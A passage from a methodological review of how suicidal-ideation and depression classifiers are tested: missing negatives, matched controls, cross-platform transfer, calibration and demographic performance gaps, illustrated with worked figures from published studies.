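The missing non-cases matter even more when researchers use DeepSuiMind to score classifiers. The two-stage system sends all of DeepSuiMind's texts to its second stage, which can work in two ways. One option uses a language model to classify each post three times, under a sensitive, a conservative and a balanced prompt, and BERT breaks ties. The other uses a language model to fill in a short form recording suicidal intent, level of distress, a plan, metaphor and hints of farewell. Small models trained on those fields then vote with BERT. The paper reports an F1 of 99.7% on indirect cases.

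All 1,605 texts are cases. With no non-cases, a false alarm is impossible, so precision is always 1 and

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall).

The F1 of 99.7% is thus the recall of 99.4% in another form. A program that labeled every text "suicidal" would score 100% on both measures, higher than the system.

The Reddit posts do include non-cases, so they can show how freely each model flags. Under its most sensitive prompt, which told it to choose "suicide" whenever in doubt, GPT-5 found 99.0% of the indirect texts. On Reddit its recall was 99.98% and its F1 was 70.96%. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

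precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.7096 × 0.9998 / (1.9996 − 0.7096) = 0.55.

The Reddit test set had 11,603 posts from r/SuicideWatch and 11,597 from r/teenagers. With this prompt, GPT-5 flagged about 11,601 of the r/SuicideWatch posts. If those were 55% of all its flags, it also flagged about 9,490 posts from r/teenagers, or 82% of them. Its F1 would then be about 71%, only slightly better than the 66.7% from flagging every post.

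The same calculation for the other models gives the fourth column below. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Recall on Reddit | F1 on Reddit | r/teenagers posts flagged (calculated) | Recall on indirect texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sensitive prompt | 99.98 | 70.96 | 82 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8 | 85.4 | 14 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, conservative prompt | 93.4 | 93.2 | 7 | 97.5 |
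| BERT | 96.7 | 97.4 | 2 | 88.5 |
| Two-stage, language model votes | 98.7 | 97.6 | 4 | 99.9 |
| Two-stage, small models vote | 98.1 | 98.0 | 2 | 99.4 |

The two-stage system found nearly all the indirect texts and flagged few of the teenagers' posts, a much better result than GPT-5's, but a detector of sadness could do the same. Nearly every text in DeepSuiMind describes someone in distress, while many posts in r/teenagers do not. The small models learned from Reddit that high distress usually means a post comes from r/SuicideWatch, and they would apply the same rule to the synthetic texts. Length may also help them tell the two sets apart, because the synthetic texts average 420 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Reddit posts 168.

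It is also unclear why GPT-5 detected only 52% of the indirect texts with the balanced prompt. It may have failed to detect the hints, or it may have classified many of the texts as unhappiness without suicidal ideation. To find out which, researchers would need to test whether GPT-5 correctly classifies sad texts without suicidal ideation. The paper illustrates the output format with an example that marks suicidal intent as true for "The world would be better off without me." How good that answer is depends on how many people who write the sentence have no such intent, and neither dataset includes them.

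### Signal words and context in group chats

SuiChat-CN, a collection of Chinese group chats, avoids part of this problem. Its cases and non-cases come from the same groups, so a model cannot succeed by recognising the forum. Wang and colleagues gathered messages from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide. Whenever a message contained a word from their list of signals, they collected the messages around it, producing 13,312 segments of about 19 messages each. Harmless segments therefore contain signal words too.

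Three psychology graduate students labelled a pilot sample and revised the guidelines three times before the main annotation. There are six categories: irrelevant, depressed mood, ideation, planning or discussion of methods, attempt, and abuse or encouragement directed at others. The researchers say the training source for their experiments was the 7,148 conversations that remained after a vote by 17 language models.

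The discarded 36% of conversations were much harder to label. Their leading label had 48% of the votes on average, compared with 80% for the conversations that were kept. Over all 11,189 conversations, a randomly chosen voter would agree with the leading label 69% of the time. Test scores would probably fall too if the test set included the discarded conversations, which the paper describes as borderline or sarcastic, among other things.

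Wang and colleagues report that 37.6% of high-risk segments, meaning those with ideation, planning or an attempt, contain only implicit signals. This is one of the few measurements of how common indirect language is, but it depends heavily on a word list. The analysis used 390 implicit words and only 52 explicit ones, although the full list has 1,366 implicit entries and 2,142 explicit ones. A segment with an explicit word outside the 52 could therefore count as wholly implicit. Many of the implicit words are abbreviations or sound-alike spellings. Someone who writes "suicide" in code is being open with readers who know the code, unlike someone who hints at it by talking about being a burden. Because every segment had to contain a listed word, the data can't be used to estimate how many people hinted without using one.

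To find out what the models relied on, the researchers gave them three examples for each category. They masked all the signal words in one test and removed the conversation around the suspicious message in the other. The table shows the median change in macro F1, calculated from the scores they list for 44 prompted models and for seven models they fine-tuned on the data.

| Information removed | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
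|---|---|---|
| Signal words | −2.0 points | −2.6 points |
| Conversation around the message | −3.4 points | −6.3 points |

Removing the conversation caused a modest median loss of 3.4 points, although Wang and colleagues conclude that context is essential for reliable assessment. Seven of the 44 prompted models did better without it. Context helped more after fine-tuning, perhaps because the models had learned how to use it. But one fine-tuned model, GLM4-Z1-9B, had a macro F1 of 80.6% from the single message, higher than any prompted model achieved with the whole conversation. Most of what the models used was evidently in that message. Context could still be decisive for a minority of segments, such as a joke about losing a game, without changing the average much.

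The masking test shows that the models did not rely entirely on the listed signal words, but they may not have learned to interpret hints. The rest of the conversation was still available when those words were masked, and no test removed both at once.

In a further experiment, eight models saw only the first 30% of each conversation. Their accuracy was 31 points lower on average than with the full text, and they recognised between 27% and 52% of attempts. This drop does not separate the effect of losing context from the effect of losing the suspicious message itself, because the researchers built each segment outwards in both directions from that message, so the first 30% will often end before it appears. They had also selected the 600 segments that earlier models most often classified correctly with the full text, which raises the full-text score and makes the fall steeper. The experiment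 does suggest that a system watching a live chat may have little evidence to use early in a conversation.

Another analysis in the paper comes closest to comparing direct and indirect language fairly. The researchers divided segments according to whether most of their signals were jargon, meaning indirect or euphemistic words, or plain words. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 67% for jargon and 68% for plain words. The categories differed more:

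| True category | Mostly jargon | Mostly plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 81% | 68% |
| Depressed mood | 54% | 70% |
| Ideation | 77% | 74% |
| Attempt | 45% | 58% |

Models recognised ideation about equally well whether people used jargon or plain words, but they missed more attempts when people used jargon. They also misclassified harmless segments more often when these contained plain words (32% against 19%). A test with no harmless segments, or with harmless segments from another forum, would not have shown this difference. The exact differences call for some caution because several models judged the same segments, while the significance tests treated their answers as independent.

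### Forecasts from earlier posts and peers

Some researchers look for indirect signs in what people write before they disclose anything. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) used an archive from April 2019 to study 500 Reddit users who had posted in r/SuicideWatch. The model received only what each person had posted before their first message there. The comparison group was 500 people who had never taken part in any mental health forum.

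They also gave the model posts by each user's peers. For each user, they mapped who had commented on whose posts, ranked the people in this network by centrality, and selected the top ten. The model then received posts these peers had written at about the same time as the user's own.

| Text given to the model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own posts | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Own posts and comments | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
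| Peers' posts only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Own posts and peers' posts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of these, plus others' replies | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The design has an advantage over the usual forum comparison because the model never sees a post from r/SuicideWatch. Two psychologists on the team read the earlier posts of 150 of the 500 users. They found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of the histories, and only indirect or vague distress in the other 13%. If they are right, the model's 85% recall from people's own posts cannot come mainly from hints that a clinician would notice.

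The choice of comparison users offers a simpler explanation. Everyone in the control group had avoided mental-health forums, while the others could have posted in forums about depression or anxiety before they reached r/SuicideWatch. The model may have learned to recognise people who discuss mental health. Consistent with this, mental health and life struggles made up 24% of the topics in posts by the r/SuicideWatch users' peers and 12% in posts by the control group's peers. A model that scores 0.82 without any text by the user is relying on information about the user's peers, which may be a risk factor but isn't indirect language.

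Shimgekar and colleagues say that noise from comments and replies caused the score to fall to 0.64 when all the text was used. The added comments may also have displaced more informative posts, because the model takes at most 512 tokens at a time. The forecast also covers a short period. On average, users moved to r/SuicideWatch within 1.5 days of their last post elsewhere. The label records a user's first post there, and the psychologists found that 84% of the first posts they read were explicit disclosures. A better control group would be people who write about depression or loneliness in other forums and do not go on to post in r/SuicideWatch.

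### Training on synthetic posts

Real posts are sensitive, hard to share and uneven in what they cover. A University of Ottawa thesis, *Suicide Ideation Detection from Social Media Using Language Models*, searched existing datasets for risk factors known from psychology. Depression and anxiety dominated, while racism, difficulties with immigration and prejudice about sexual orientation were absent. The thesis then used several language models to write new posts about the missing subjects.

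Classifiers trained only on the synthetic posts had an F-score of 82% on real ones. Classifiers trained on the synthetic posts plus 30% of the real data did better than those trained on all the real data alone. This is good evidence that synthetic text can replace some real text in training, so many people's posts would not need to be collected. However, the synthetic posts had a narrower vocabulary, and the 82% was measured on existing real data, in which the missing subjects hardly appear. The score therefore does not show whether the classifiers now work for someone who writes about racism or immigration. *SynSym* (2026) raises a related concern about earlier synthetic data for mental disorders, most of which had only two categories and imitated a single platform.

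The label on a synthetic post records what the researchers asked for. If they ask a model for suicidal posts about immigration but no ordinary posts on the same subject, a classifier can learn that immigration itself is a sign of suicidal ideation. The thesis also reports that, after training on the added posts, classifiers represent several of the neglected risk factors more distinctly. They may have learned more about those subjects or become more likely to flag them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which also studies added posts on selected topics, suggests strengthening or suppressing one of these internal features to see whether the classifier's answer changes, which could help distinguish the two explanations. If strengthening only the immigration feature made the classifier flag a safe post, the classifier would have learned a shortcut.

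### Matched negatives and other requirements of a sound test

A matched negative is a text without suicidal ideation that resembles a case in every other respect that researchers can control. If the case is a post by someone who lost a job and hints that they are a burden, the matched negative could be an equally long and unhappy post from the same forum by an unemployed person who is not suicidal. To see how much the choice of negatives matters, suppose that three classifiers read 200 indirect cases, 200 casual posts and 200 matched negatives.

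| | Flags everything | Flags distress | Responds to hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect cases flagged | 200 | 190 | 160 |
| Casual posts flagged | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Matched negatives flagged | 200 | 180 | 40 |
| F1, cases only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| F1, cases and casual posts | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| F1, cases and matched negatives | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

When the test set contains only suicidal posts, as in DeepSuiMind, a classifier that labels every post suicidal scores highest and one that responds to hints scores lowest. Adding casual posts, like many of those in r/teenagers, shows that the first classifier is useless, but a classifier that detects distress then scores highest. Only negatives matched for distress show that this classifier cannot distinguish unhappy people who are suicidal from unhappy people who are not.

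To build such a set, researchers could ask forum users about suicidal thoughts soon after they post, then pair people who wrote similar posts but gave different answers. This is slow and expensive, and some people will deny their thoughts, but the labels would not depend on a reader's guess. A cheaper method is to have the same writers, human or machine, produce both halves of each pair from the same situation, one with suicidal ideation and one without. Both halves would share any quirks of machine-written text, but the labels would reflect only what the writers intended. For group chats, researchers could keep an ambiguous message fixed and change the conversation around it to test directly whether a classifier uses context.

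Matching can also be too strict, because even the best possible model would score no better than chance on pairs with identical wording. Researchers should therefore estimate informed human readers' accuracy on the same pairs and judge a classifier against it.

The test should report recall separately for direct and indirect cases, along with the share of matched negatives that the classifier flags. It also needs enough cases of each kind, because a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way with 200 indirect cases and more than 12 with 40. Posts that annotators cannot agree on should form a separate group, scored against the distribution of their votes. Cases should also come from a source other than a keyword search.

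Simple baselines can catch shortcuts that the matching missed. If a model given only length, topic or forum name scores well, the pairs still differ in that feature. Researchers can also test the classifier on examples where a suspected cue points to the wrong label. For suicidal language, these would be brief, joking posts by people who have suicidal ideation and long, sad posts by people who do not. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, accuracy often fell when topic or style cues were misleading, in one comparison from 80% to 25%.

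## What happens when a classifier moves to a new platform

A classifier that does well on a fair test of Reddit posts may still do badly on text messages or conversations with a chatbot. Three changes can lower its score after such a move:

- Language: people write differently, so the cues the classifier learned are missing or misleading.
- Base rate: true cases are rarer or more common than before.
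- Label meaning: the people who labelled the new data counted different things as a case.

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts from its original platform and flags 160 of the 200 cases and 40 of the 800 non-cases. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing.

| | Cases | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
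| Different language | 200 | 100 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Lower base rate | 40 | 32 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Broader label | 300 | 170 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

If people on the new platform use different language, the classifier misses 100 cases instead of 40. If the base rate is lower, the classifier still flags 80% of cases and 5% of non-cases, so its AUC would stay the same, but its F1 falls because false alarms now outnumber correct flags. If the label is broader, the posts and flags are the same as on the original platform, but the annotators count another 100 posts as cases because those posts hint at suicidal ideation, and the classifier flagged only 10 of them.

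An operator can respond to new language by training the classifier on it, and to a new base rate by adjusting the threshold. If the label means something different on the new platform, the operator first has to decide what the classifier should detect. Most transfer tests change the language, the base rate and the label's meaning all at once, so an operator can't tell from a lower score which response would help.

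### Depression classifiers on Twitter and Reddit

A much-cited transfer test concerns depression rather than suicidal ideation. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Their code repository, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization* (2020), lists two datasets from Twitter and three from Reddit. The depression labels are proxies. In some of the datasets, people are labeled depressed because they stated a diagnosis. In another, Topic-Restricted Text, the label is based on taking part in the forum r/depression, and the comparison group comes from the general forum r/AskReddit.

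The classifiers lost substantial accuracy when they moved between platforms. Harrigian and colleagues also found confounds, meaning differences between the depressed and comparison groups that are not reliably related to depression. These can inflate scores within one dataset. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) list the factors that the 2020 study examined: dataset size, the balance of cases and non-cases, mismatches in time, the delay between training and use, and self-disclosure bias. They also credit the study with ways to reduce topic artefacts.

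A classifier trained to distinguish r/depression from r/AskReddit has an obvious problem, because it can learn the difference in topic. If the training labels rely on self-disclosure, it can learn to recognise openness about a diagnosis instead of depression itself. Problems caused by when the posts were written can be harder to notice. In Twitter data from 2015, Harrigian and Dredze found unusually many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato in the depressed group, partly because fans were discussing the mental health of young celebrities. The comparison group had unusually many daily horoscope tweets. A classifier could gain accuracy by treating horoscopes as a sign of good mental health, but that would hardly help it on Reddit, or on Twitter a few years later. The researchers filtered out these tweets before measuring accuracy.

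The problem also arises within one platform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, note that three Reddit datasets for depression differ in the forums they include, the years they cover and the rules for labelling users. A later comparison of depression models, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, reports that performance fell consistently when models moved across platforms, although the best model had an F1 of 0.918 on its original data.

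### An audit with three data sources

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, measured how large the losses can be. They trained models on 35,556 posts from a collection on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, with each post labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They tested the models on other posts from the collection, on 6,257 Reddit comments and on 2,883 tweets. Their audit covered AUC, calibration, statistical significance, differences between platforms in the models' predictions, and the words that most influenced those predictions.

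The table shows AUC and calibration error for three of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Model | AUC: Kaggle | AUC: Reddit | AUC: Twitter | Calibration error: Kaggle | Calibration error: Reddit | Calibration error: Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
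| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The models' scores fell from near perfect to not much better than guessing. For depression, BERT's recall was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on Kaggle. But these figures overstate the loss from a change of platform alone, because the labels also changed. The Reddit comments and tweets came with emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted into mental-health labels. Sadness became depression, fear became anxiety and anger became stress. On Reddit, annoyance also became stress, so a comment from someone annoyed about a film counts as stress, and a model that gives it the more reasonable label of normal is marked wrong.

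Pall and Yadav tried three other ways of grouping the labels, found similar falls, and concluded that the relabelling had not caused them. Yet every grouping still treats a passing emotion as a sign of a mental-health condition. Even the simplest, which separates normal comments from all others, counts the annoyed film-goer as a case. Two of the groupings also gave identical results for every model, so they add little as separate checks.

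A fourth model had already learned to recognise emotions from the Reddit collection that supplied the test comments, so their language was not new to it. After training on the Kaggle posts, its AUC on those comments was still only 0.70. The Kaggle training may have overwritten some of what it knew, but unfamiliar language cannot explain much of such a low score. The labels' different meanings in the two datasets probably explain more.

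Post length also affects performance. The Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, the Reddit comments 13.5 and the tweets 19. The models processed at most 64 tokens of each post, which truncated 59% of the Kaggle test posts, but even a truncated post usually contained more text than a whole Reddit comment. A comment of 13 words often gives too little evidence for anyone to judge its author's mental health, so some of the fall in performance would remain even for a model trained on Reddit from the start.

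The starting score of 0.98 may be too high. The Kaggle collection combines posts from several social media platforms, and if some categories came mostly from one source, a model could score well by recognising the source. The base rate also changed, from 57% of posts with the depression label in the Kaggle data to 7% of comments in the Reddit data. This change affects F1 and calibration but does not directly affect AUC.

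In 14 of 16 comparisons, the ten words that most influenced a model on Kaggle had no overlap with the ten that most influenced it on Twitter. One would expect this if the model had learned wording specific to Kaggle, but the lists could also differ because people use different words on different platforms. Pall and Yadav also acknowledge that their method of finding influential words does not always reflect how a model decides.

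### Repairing calibration and repairing ranking

The audit compares two remedies, both of which need labelled examples from the new platform. Temperature scaling makes an overconfident model less confident. A model first produces a score *z* for each category and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number *T* before that step:

*p*(category *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

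Suppose a model gives two categories scores of 4 and 0. With *T* = 1, the leading category has a probability of 98%. With *T* = 8, close to the value that suited BERT on Twitter, the probability is 62%. The same category leads, but the stated confidence is much closer to how often such a model is right.

Pall and Yadav chose the temperature *T* using 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets and tested the result on the rest. The average calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.04, while AUC hardly changed (−0.01 to +0.03). With two categories, dividing the scores by a positive number cannot change the order of the posts, and with four it can change it only a little. Temperature scaling therefore helps an operator who sets a threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is, since that calculation needs accurate probabilities, but it does not help detect a hint that the model ranked below thousands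 of harmless messages.

The other remedy was to continue training each model on the same few hundred examples. AUC rose by 0.216 on average, or by 0.197 without one unusually large gain. BERT's AUC on Reddit, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.82, recovering about half of its earlier loss. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the smallest was 0.166.

Training on Reddit or Twitter posts also taught the models the new labels, including the rule that anger counts as stress, so their improvement may not come only from learning how people write on those platforms. The two highest AUCs after this training fit this explanation. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa had been trained to classify emotions before the study, and its AUC on Twitter rose from 0.61 to 0.96 after training on just 286 tweets. The AUC of the model already trained on the Reddit emotion labels rose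 from 0.70 to 0.93 on Reddit. Both models could probably recognise the emotions already and only needed to learn which of the four categories each one belonged to.

### The same people on Facebook and in text messages

Following the same people from one platform to another better isolates the effect of language. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, collected Facebook posts and text messages from 120 American adults, who also completed questionnaires on depression (the PHQ-9, a nine-question symptom screen), stress and life satisfaction.

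The participants wrote more about leisure and pleasant feelings on Facebook, while in text messages they more often made plans, asked for things and said "yes" and "okay". The researchers took models trained on other people's Facebook posts and applied them to the participants' posts and messages. They then correlated the models' estimates with the questionnaire answers, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship.

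| | Word-based model: Facebook | Word-based model: texts | RoBERTa model: Facebook | RoBERTa model: texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stress | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.45 | Not tested | Not tested |

The differences between Facebook and text messages were not statistically significant for any of the three mental-health measures. They were significant for age and gender, and accuracy for gender fell from 91% to 80%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained on Facebook can be used for text messages.

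In their study, only the writing changed. The people, their questionnaire answers and the share who were depressed were the same for both kinds of text. In the audit, the people, the labels and the base rate changed as well. The smaller losses among the 120 adults support the idea that changes in labels and populations, not just in language, cause much of the drop in performance in other transfer tests. Several of these changes also occurred together when the schizophrenia classifiers failed on patients.

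Still, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the correlations were similar. With 120 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the study could easily miss a real drop. The RoBERTa model's correlation with depression fell from 0.25 to 0.08, which would matter in practice if it were real. The correlations on Facebook were also low to begin with, so they had less room to fall than the performance of a classifier with an AUC of 0.98. And each estimate drew on a median of 3,607 words of text messages per person, while a safety classifier may have to judge a few sentences.

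Liu and colleagues also trained new models on the participants' own text. Models trained on text messages correlated with depression at 0.32 on Facebook posts but at only 0.09 on text messages. This apparent benefit from transfer is suspicious because, when the two kinds of text differed, the researchers appear to have trained and tested on the same 120 people. A model may therefore have recognised a person's writing style and reproduced that person's answers. The tests within one kind of text avoided this problem by always testing a model on someone left out of its training data.

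*StressRoBERTa* (2025) also reports successful transfer, with an F1 of 82% for detecting stress in tweets. Its developers had given the model extra training on Reddit text about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Such a model is usually still trained for its task on labelled posts from the new platform, so the score is better evidence for the value of the extra training than for moving a finished classifier unchanged.

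### Limiting a model to symptoms

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this failure during training by restricting the model to evidence of symptoms. A model that fails on new platforms because it learned shortcuts may do better with this restriction. They built nine small classifiers, one for each symptom in the PHQ-9, such as poor sleep, fatigue or low self-esteem. For training data, they collected posts that matched phrases like "can't sleep" and removed posts about other people, hypothetical cases and negated statements. They then froze these classifiers and trained a second model to classify users as depressed or not, using only the nine symptom scores for each post as input.

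This system was compared with a BERT model that could use anything in the text. All three datasets came from Reddit. RSDD and eRisk count users as depressed if they stated a diagnosis, while Topic-Restricted Text relies on forum membership to label them. RSDD also leaves out posts from mental-health forums. The table shows the AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | Symptom scores |
|---|---|---|---|
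| Topic-Restricted Text | Topic-Restricted Text | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| | Topic-Restricted Text | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | Topic-Restricted Text | 0.83 | 0.90 |

BERT did better than the symptom model on the training dataset, but the symptom model usually matched or beat it on the others. The symptom model's advantage was clearest when models trained on forum membership were tested on RSDD, where its AUC fell only to 0.78 while BERT's fell to 0.66. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned to recognise topics or styles from r/AskReddit. When they gave the symptom model one additional score that it could learn freely, and so could use for shortcuts, its AUC on the same test dropped to 0.59 and the advantage disappeared.

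Across all six transfers, though, the symptom model's average AUC was only about 0.03 higher than BERT's. BERT's performance dropped little in transfer when it was trained on RSDD, a dataset that uses matched comparison users and excludes mental-health forums. Careful data collection may therefore achieve much of what the symptom model was designed to do.

The BERT model trained on forum membership had an AUC of 0.84 on eRisk but an F1 of only 0.15, against 0.41 for the symptom model. BERT still ranked depressed users above others most of the time, so its low F1 must be largely due to a classification threshold that no longer suited its scores. The share of depressed users was similar in the two datasets, at 11% and 13%, so a change in the base rate was not the main cause. Choosing a new threshold on a sample of eRisk users could have recovered some of the loss without retraining.

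The nine symptoms were not designed to capture indirect suicidal language. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, but none about being a burden to others. The closest item covers feeling like a failure or having let one's family down. A model limited to these scores might treat "The world would be better off without me" as low self-esteem and miss its possible suicidal meaning. A similar system for suicidal ideation would need its own list of signs, including burdensomeness and farewells, and classifiers that recognise them in more than a few fixed phrases.

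### Changes over time

Language also changes over time on the same platform. In the ageing Twitter data from 2015, training on newer tweets had not improved performance on recent posts, but Harrigian and Dredze found that it reduced performance on older ones. A classifier trained on tweets from 2018–2021 had an AUC of 0.65 on tweets from 2012–2015, compared with 0.71 for one trained on tweets from that earlier period.

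Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in what a classifier estimates. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, studied words whose meaning shifted during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each word, they listed the words used most similarly in 2019 and in 2020, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. "Panic" was close to "anxiety" and "rage" in 2019, but to "hysteria" and "misinformation" in 2020, as people wrote about panic buying. The meaning of "isolated" shifted from feeling detached towards being in quarantine.

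They then trained depression classifiers with different vocabularies, some limited to words with stable meanings, and applied them to tweets and Reddit posts from January 2019 to July 2020. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on older, labelled data, but gave significantly different estimates of how much depression had changed during the pandemic. Past accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one estimate to another. Coded references to suicide may change faster than ordinary words, since people often adopt them to avoid filters and drop them once the filters detect them.

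Stable scores don't show that a classifier is still accurate, since a model that gave every post the same score would also be stable. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's average risk scores for several Reddit forums were stable from January 2024 to July 2025, with a moderate rise in early 2025. The paper treats this stability as useful for monitoring, but without new labels nobody can tell whether the rise reflects greater distress or a change in how people write.

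### From forums to chatbot conversations

Few studies have tested transfer on suicide data, and most of those tests stay within Reddit. Karthiga and colleagues' system lost only about three points of F1 on a second collection that also used forum labels, while the two classifiers that Dzafic and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when psychiatrists' labels replaced forum labels. The change in the kind of label seems to explain the difference, though the two studies used different models, and the psychiatrists judged users rather than single posts.

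In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, BERT's recall fell only from 97% on Reddit to 88% on DeepSuiMind, a set of machine-written texts that express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The DeepSuiMind test included no non-suicidal texts, so it could not measure false alarms.

There appear to be no published tests that train a classifier on forum posts and score it on real conversations with a chatbot. Wang and colleagues used real group chats, but they fine-tuned and tested their models on the same collection. Stamatis and colleagues used real chatbot conversations, but with a language model instead of a forum-trained classifier. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used 90 simulated conversations in which language models played users, some of whom disclosed their thoughts only vaguely. Three clinicians rated how well the chatbots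 responded, which doesn't measure whether a classifier can find the users at risk.

A move from forums to chatbots would involve all three kinds of change. People who post in a support forum usually explain their situation to strangers in one long message, while chatbot users write short messages, ask for help with unrelated tasks and make up stories. Half the posts in a popular training collection are cases, but OpenAI reported explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in only 0.15% of weekly users. The label would also have to change from "posted in r/SuicideWatch" to something like "needs a protective response now".

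The rarity of cases also makes the most effective remedy from the audit laborious. At a base rate of 0.15%, 625 randomly chosen users would include about one case, too few to train on. Finding 100 cases would mean reviewing conversations from about 67,000 users. An operator could use an existing classifier to search for likely cases, but this would mostly find language the classifier already detects, so the new training data would still lack the hints it misses.

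Prompted models might be less affected by a new platform's language, because they were trained on text from many platforms. Pall and Yadav did not test any prompted models. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight labelled examples from one depression dataset and tested it on another. On samples where half the users were depressed, its F1 was between 0.49 and 0.61, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging everyone. GPT-3 is far too old to show how current models would do. Even a much better model would depend on the definition of a case in its prompt and would need a threshold that suits the new platform's base rate.

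A convincing test would follow the design of the Facebook study. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate both their forum posts and their chatbot conversations, give everyone the same questionnaire on suicidal thoughts close to the time of writing, and test one classifier on both kinds of text. They would need to exclude the volunteers' text from the training data and recruit far more than 120 people, because only some would have suicidal ideation and fewer would express it indirectly.

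## How performance differs between demographic groups

A classifier can also perform poorly for some users of the platform it was trained on. Most audits compare users by gender, race, age or language, though the users of different platforms can also be compared as groups.

A performance gap is a difference between groups in recall, false alarm rate or calibration. Suppose a classifier reads messages from two groups of 1,000 people, and each group has 100 true cases.

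| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged (of 100) | 80 | 40 |
| Non-cases flagged (of 900) | 60 | 20 |
| Total errors | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 57% | 67% |

Accuracy is the same in both groups, and precision is higher in group B, but the classifier misses 60 people at risk in group B and only 20 in group A. This could happen if people in group B hint at suicidal thoughts more often than they state them.

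A calibration gap between groups means that the same predicted probability corresponds to different actual risks. Suppose that, among people to whom the classifier assigns a probability of 20%, 20% of those in group A are cases but 40% of those in group B are. If both groups have the same threshold, people in group B must reach a higher actual risk before anyone responds.

### Two Twitter datasets for depression

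In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze trained depression classifiers on two Twitter datasets, one with 950 users and one with 2,800. Half the users in each dataset had said they were diagnosed with depression. The others were comparison users of similar estimated age and gender.

Neither dataset recorded race, so the researchers estimated race and gender from the words in each person's tweets. Both datasets overrepresented women and White users and underrepresented Hispanic or Latino users, relative to estimates for depressed Twitter users in the United States. The training portion of the smaller dataset had no Hispanic or Latino men. The researchers combined Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino users into one category, people of colour, because there were so few of them.

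They also retrained the classifier on versions of the larger dataset with different mixes of groups. One version followed estimated US depression rates, and another had equal numbers from each group. The table shows the average F1.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset | Larger, matched to US rates | Larger, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
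| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The results in Aguirre and colleagues' table don't consistently support their conclusion that the classifiers perform worse on people of colour. Women of colour had the lowest F1 score in the smaller dataset and the highest in the larger one, although the two datasets were built in nearly the same way. Both results may depend on a handful of people. The paper's narrow margins of error reflect variation between repeated training runs on the same users, so they don't show how well the classifiers would perform on new users. F1 also depends on the base rate, which may differ between the groups.

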